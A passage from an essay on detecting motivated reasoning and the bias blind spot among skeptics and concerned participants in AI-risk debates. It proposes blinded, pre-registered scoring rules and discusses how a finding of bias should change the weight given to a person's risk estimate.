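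The second class didn't claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take. People notice these failings in themselves, at least afterwards, whereas a biased judgement feels like any other judgement. Pronin and colleagues concluded that vanity can't fully explain the blind spot. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated the work with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. For biases, the difference between how people rated themselves and others was about one standard deviation. Unlike the original study, the replication also found a difference for the ordinary failings, of about a third of a standard deviation, so vanity may matter more than the first results suggested.

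Disagreement makes this worse. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that people assume they see an issue as it really is, so they look for a distortion in anyone who has the same information but disagrees. People also trust their own introspection much more than other people's, which helps explain the mistake Yim describes, where people find no bias in themselves and blame their opponent.

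Warning people about a bias doesn't seem to be enough. In one experiment in *I AM Being Fair*, the researchers explained to participants how liking someone biases judgements of a conflict and asked them to correct for it, but they failed to do so.

Researchers can also engage in motivated reasoning. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, five of the 29 scholars surveyed said their opponent had changed their mind too little given the results. None said the results had supported the opponent's view more than their own. People whose theories did well may have been more willing to answer the survey, but the paper also gives motivated reasoning as a possible explanation.

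An AI exercise could measure the blind spot directly by having all participants predict their own scores and the other group's before the tests. The blind spot also affects the investigator's starting probability. With the adjusted ratio of 5.1, an investigator who started at 10% would end at 36%, and one who started at 60% would end at 88%. Publishing the ratio is therefore better than publishing a verdict, because readers can apply it to their own starting probability.

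### Rules for a fair report

Both camps should agree in writing, before any data come in, on the measures, the thresholds and the probabilities that will turn results into likelihood ratios. Scholars in the survey of adversarial collaborators recommended agreements of this kind, "almost as a contract". Bowes and colleagues left the threshold open because they considered any precise cut-off arbitrary. That is reasonable for a theory about voters but much riskier for a judgement about particular people, because whoever sets the threshold afterwards will already know who it will count against.

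Both groups have to take the same tests, with as many reassuring arguments as alarming ones and the same threshold for failure. If organisers question the motives of people paid by safety organisations, they should ask the same questions about people paid by AI companies.

Scorers should not know a participant's risk estimate or group. An assistant can easily hide this in numerical data by labelling the groups "Group A" and "Group B" until the analysis is finished. One arbiter in the survey even wrote up the results before learning which experimental condition was which. Written answers usually reveal the writer's side, so two scorers, one from each camp, could judge them separately and publish how often they disagreed. Some of the surveyed scholars also recommended giving the analysis to junior researchers, who have less invested in either theory.

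Finally, the organisers should commit to publishing every result, whichever side it favours. If the measures are independent, a perfectly principled participant has an 83% chance of failing at least one of the five under the invented figures above, so a report that mentioned only failures could make almost anybody look biased. Each participant should also see their own results before publication and be able to add a reply.

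### The objection that this is an ad hominem

Participants may object that looking for motivated reasoning avoids the argument. If a safety researcher says that training could give AI systems unintended goals, the researcher's salary has no bearing on whether that is true. Someone who replies by discussing motives has changed the subject, and could use the same reply equally well against any opponent.

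The objection is right about arguments, but a risk estimate isn't an argument. It condenses years of reading and many small judgements that nobody else can check, so anyone who adopts the number is relying on the person who gave it, and that person's reliability is relevant, as a witness's is. Some premises in arguments also depend partly on the judgement of the person offering them. If a participant supports a premise with their private impression of how careful AI companies are, evidence that their judgement is biased weakens that premise, though it wouldn't weaken one supported by a published experiment.

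A more practical version of the objection is that diagnosing motivated reasoning damages the debate even when the diagnosis is accurate. The experiments in *When disagreement gets ugly* give this some support. People tended to see those who disagreed with them as biased, and participants who were prompted to see their opponents that way responded more confrontationally. If the organisers announce in week three that half the concerned group is engaged in motivated reasoning, there will probably be little useful discussion in week four. They should therefore wait until the exchange of arguments has finished before releasing the scores, use aliases, and publish each side's strongest unanswered arguments next to the scores.

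### What a positive finding changes

A positive finding justifies giving less weight to a person's estimate. Suppose a user averages the skeptic's 0.1% and the concerned participant's 25% in log-odds, which gives 1.8%. If the evidence suggests that the concerned participant's reasoning is motivated, reducing that participant's weight from a half to a quarter lowers the average to 0.4%. If the skeptic's reasoning seems motivated instead, the same reduction in the skeptic's weight raises the average to 7.2%.

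The size of the reduction is a separate judgement, because a motive that is almost certainly present may have only a small effect. A 91% chance that someone has a directional motive doesn't mean that 91% of their estimate comes from it. Where the exercise has measured the effect, correcting the estimate is better than discounting it. For example, the invented skeptic read two equally strong opposing arguments and went from 2% to 2.8% and then to 1.2%. If they had given both arguments the same weight, they would have returned to 2%. The concerned participant would have returned to 30% instead of ending at 41%. This corrects only for how they weighed those two arguments, and not for any bias from the years before the exercise.

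A finding of motivated reasoning is a reason to check the person's premises and look for considerations they left out, since a motivated person may say only true things and still omit the inconvenient ones. It doesn't justify rejecting their arguments. If the premises of an argument hold up, it is as strong as it would be coming from anyone else.
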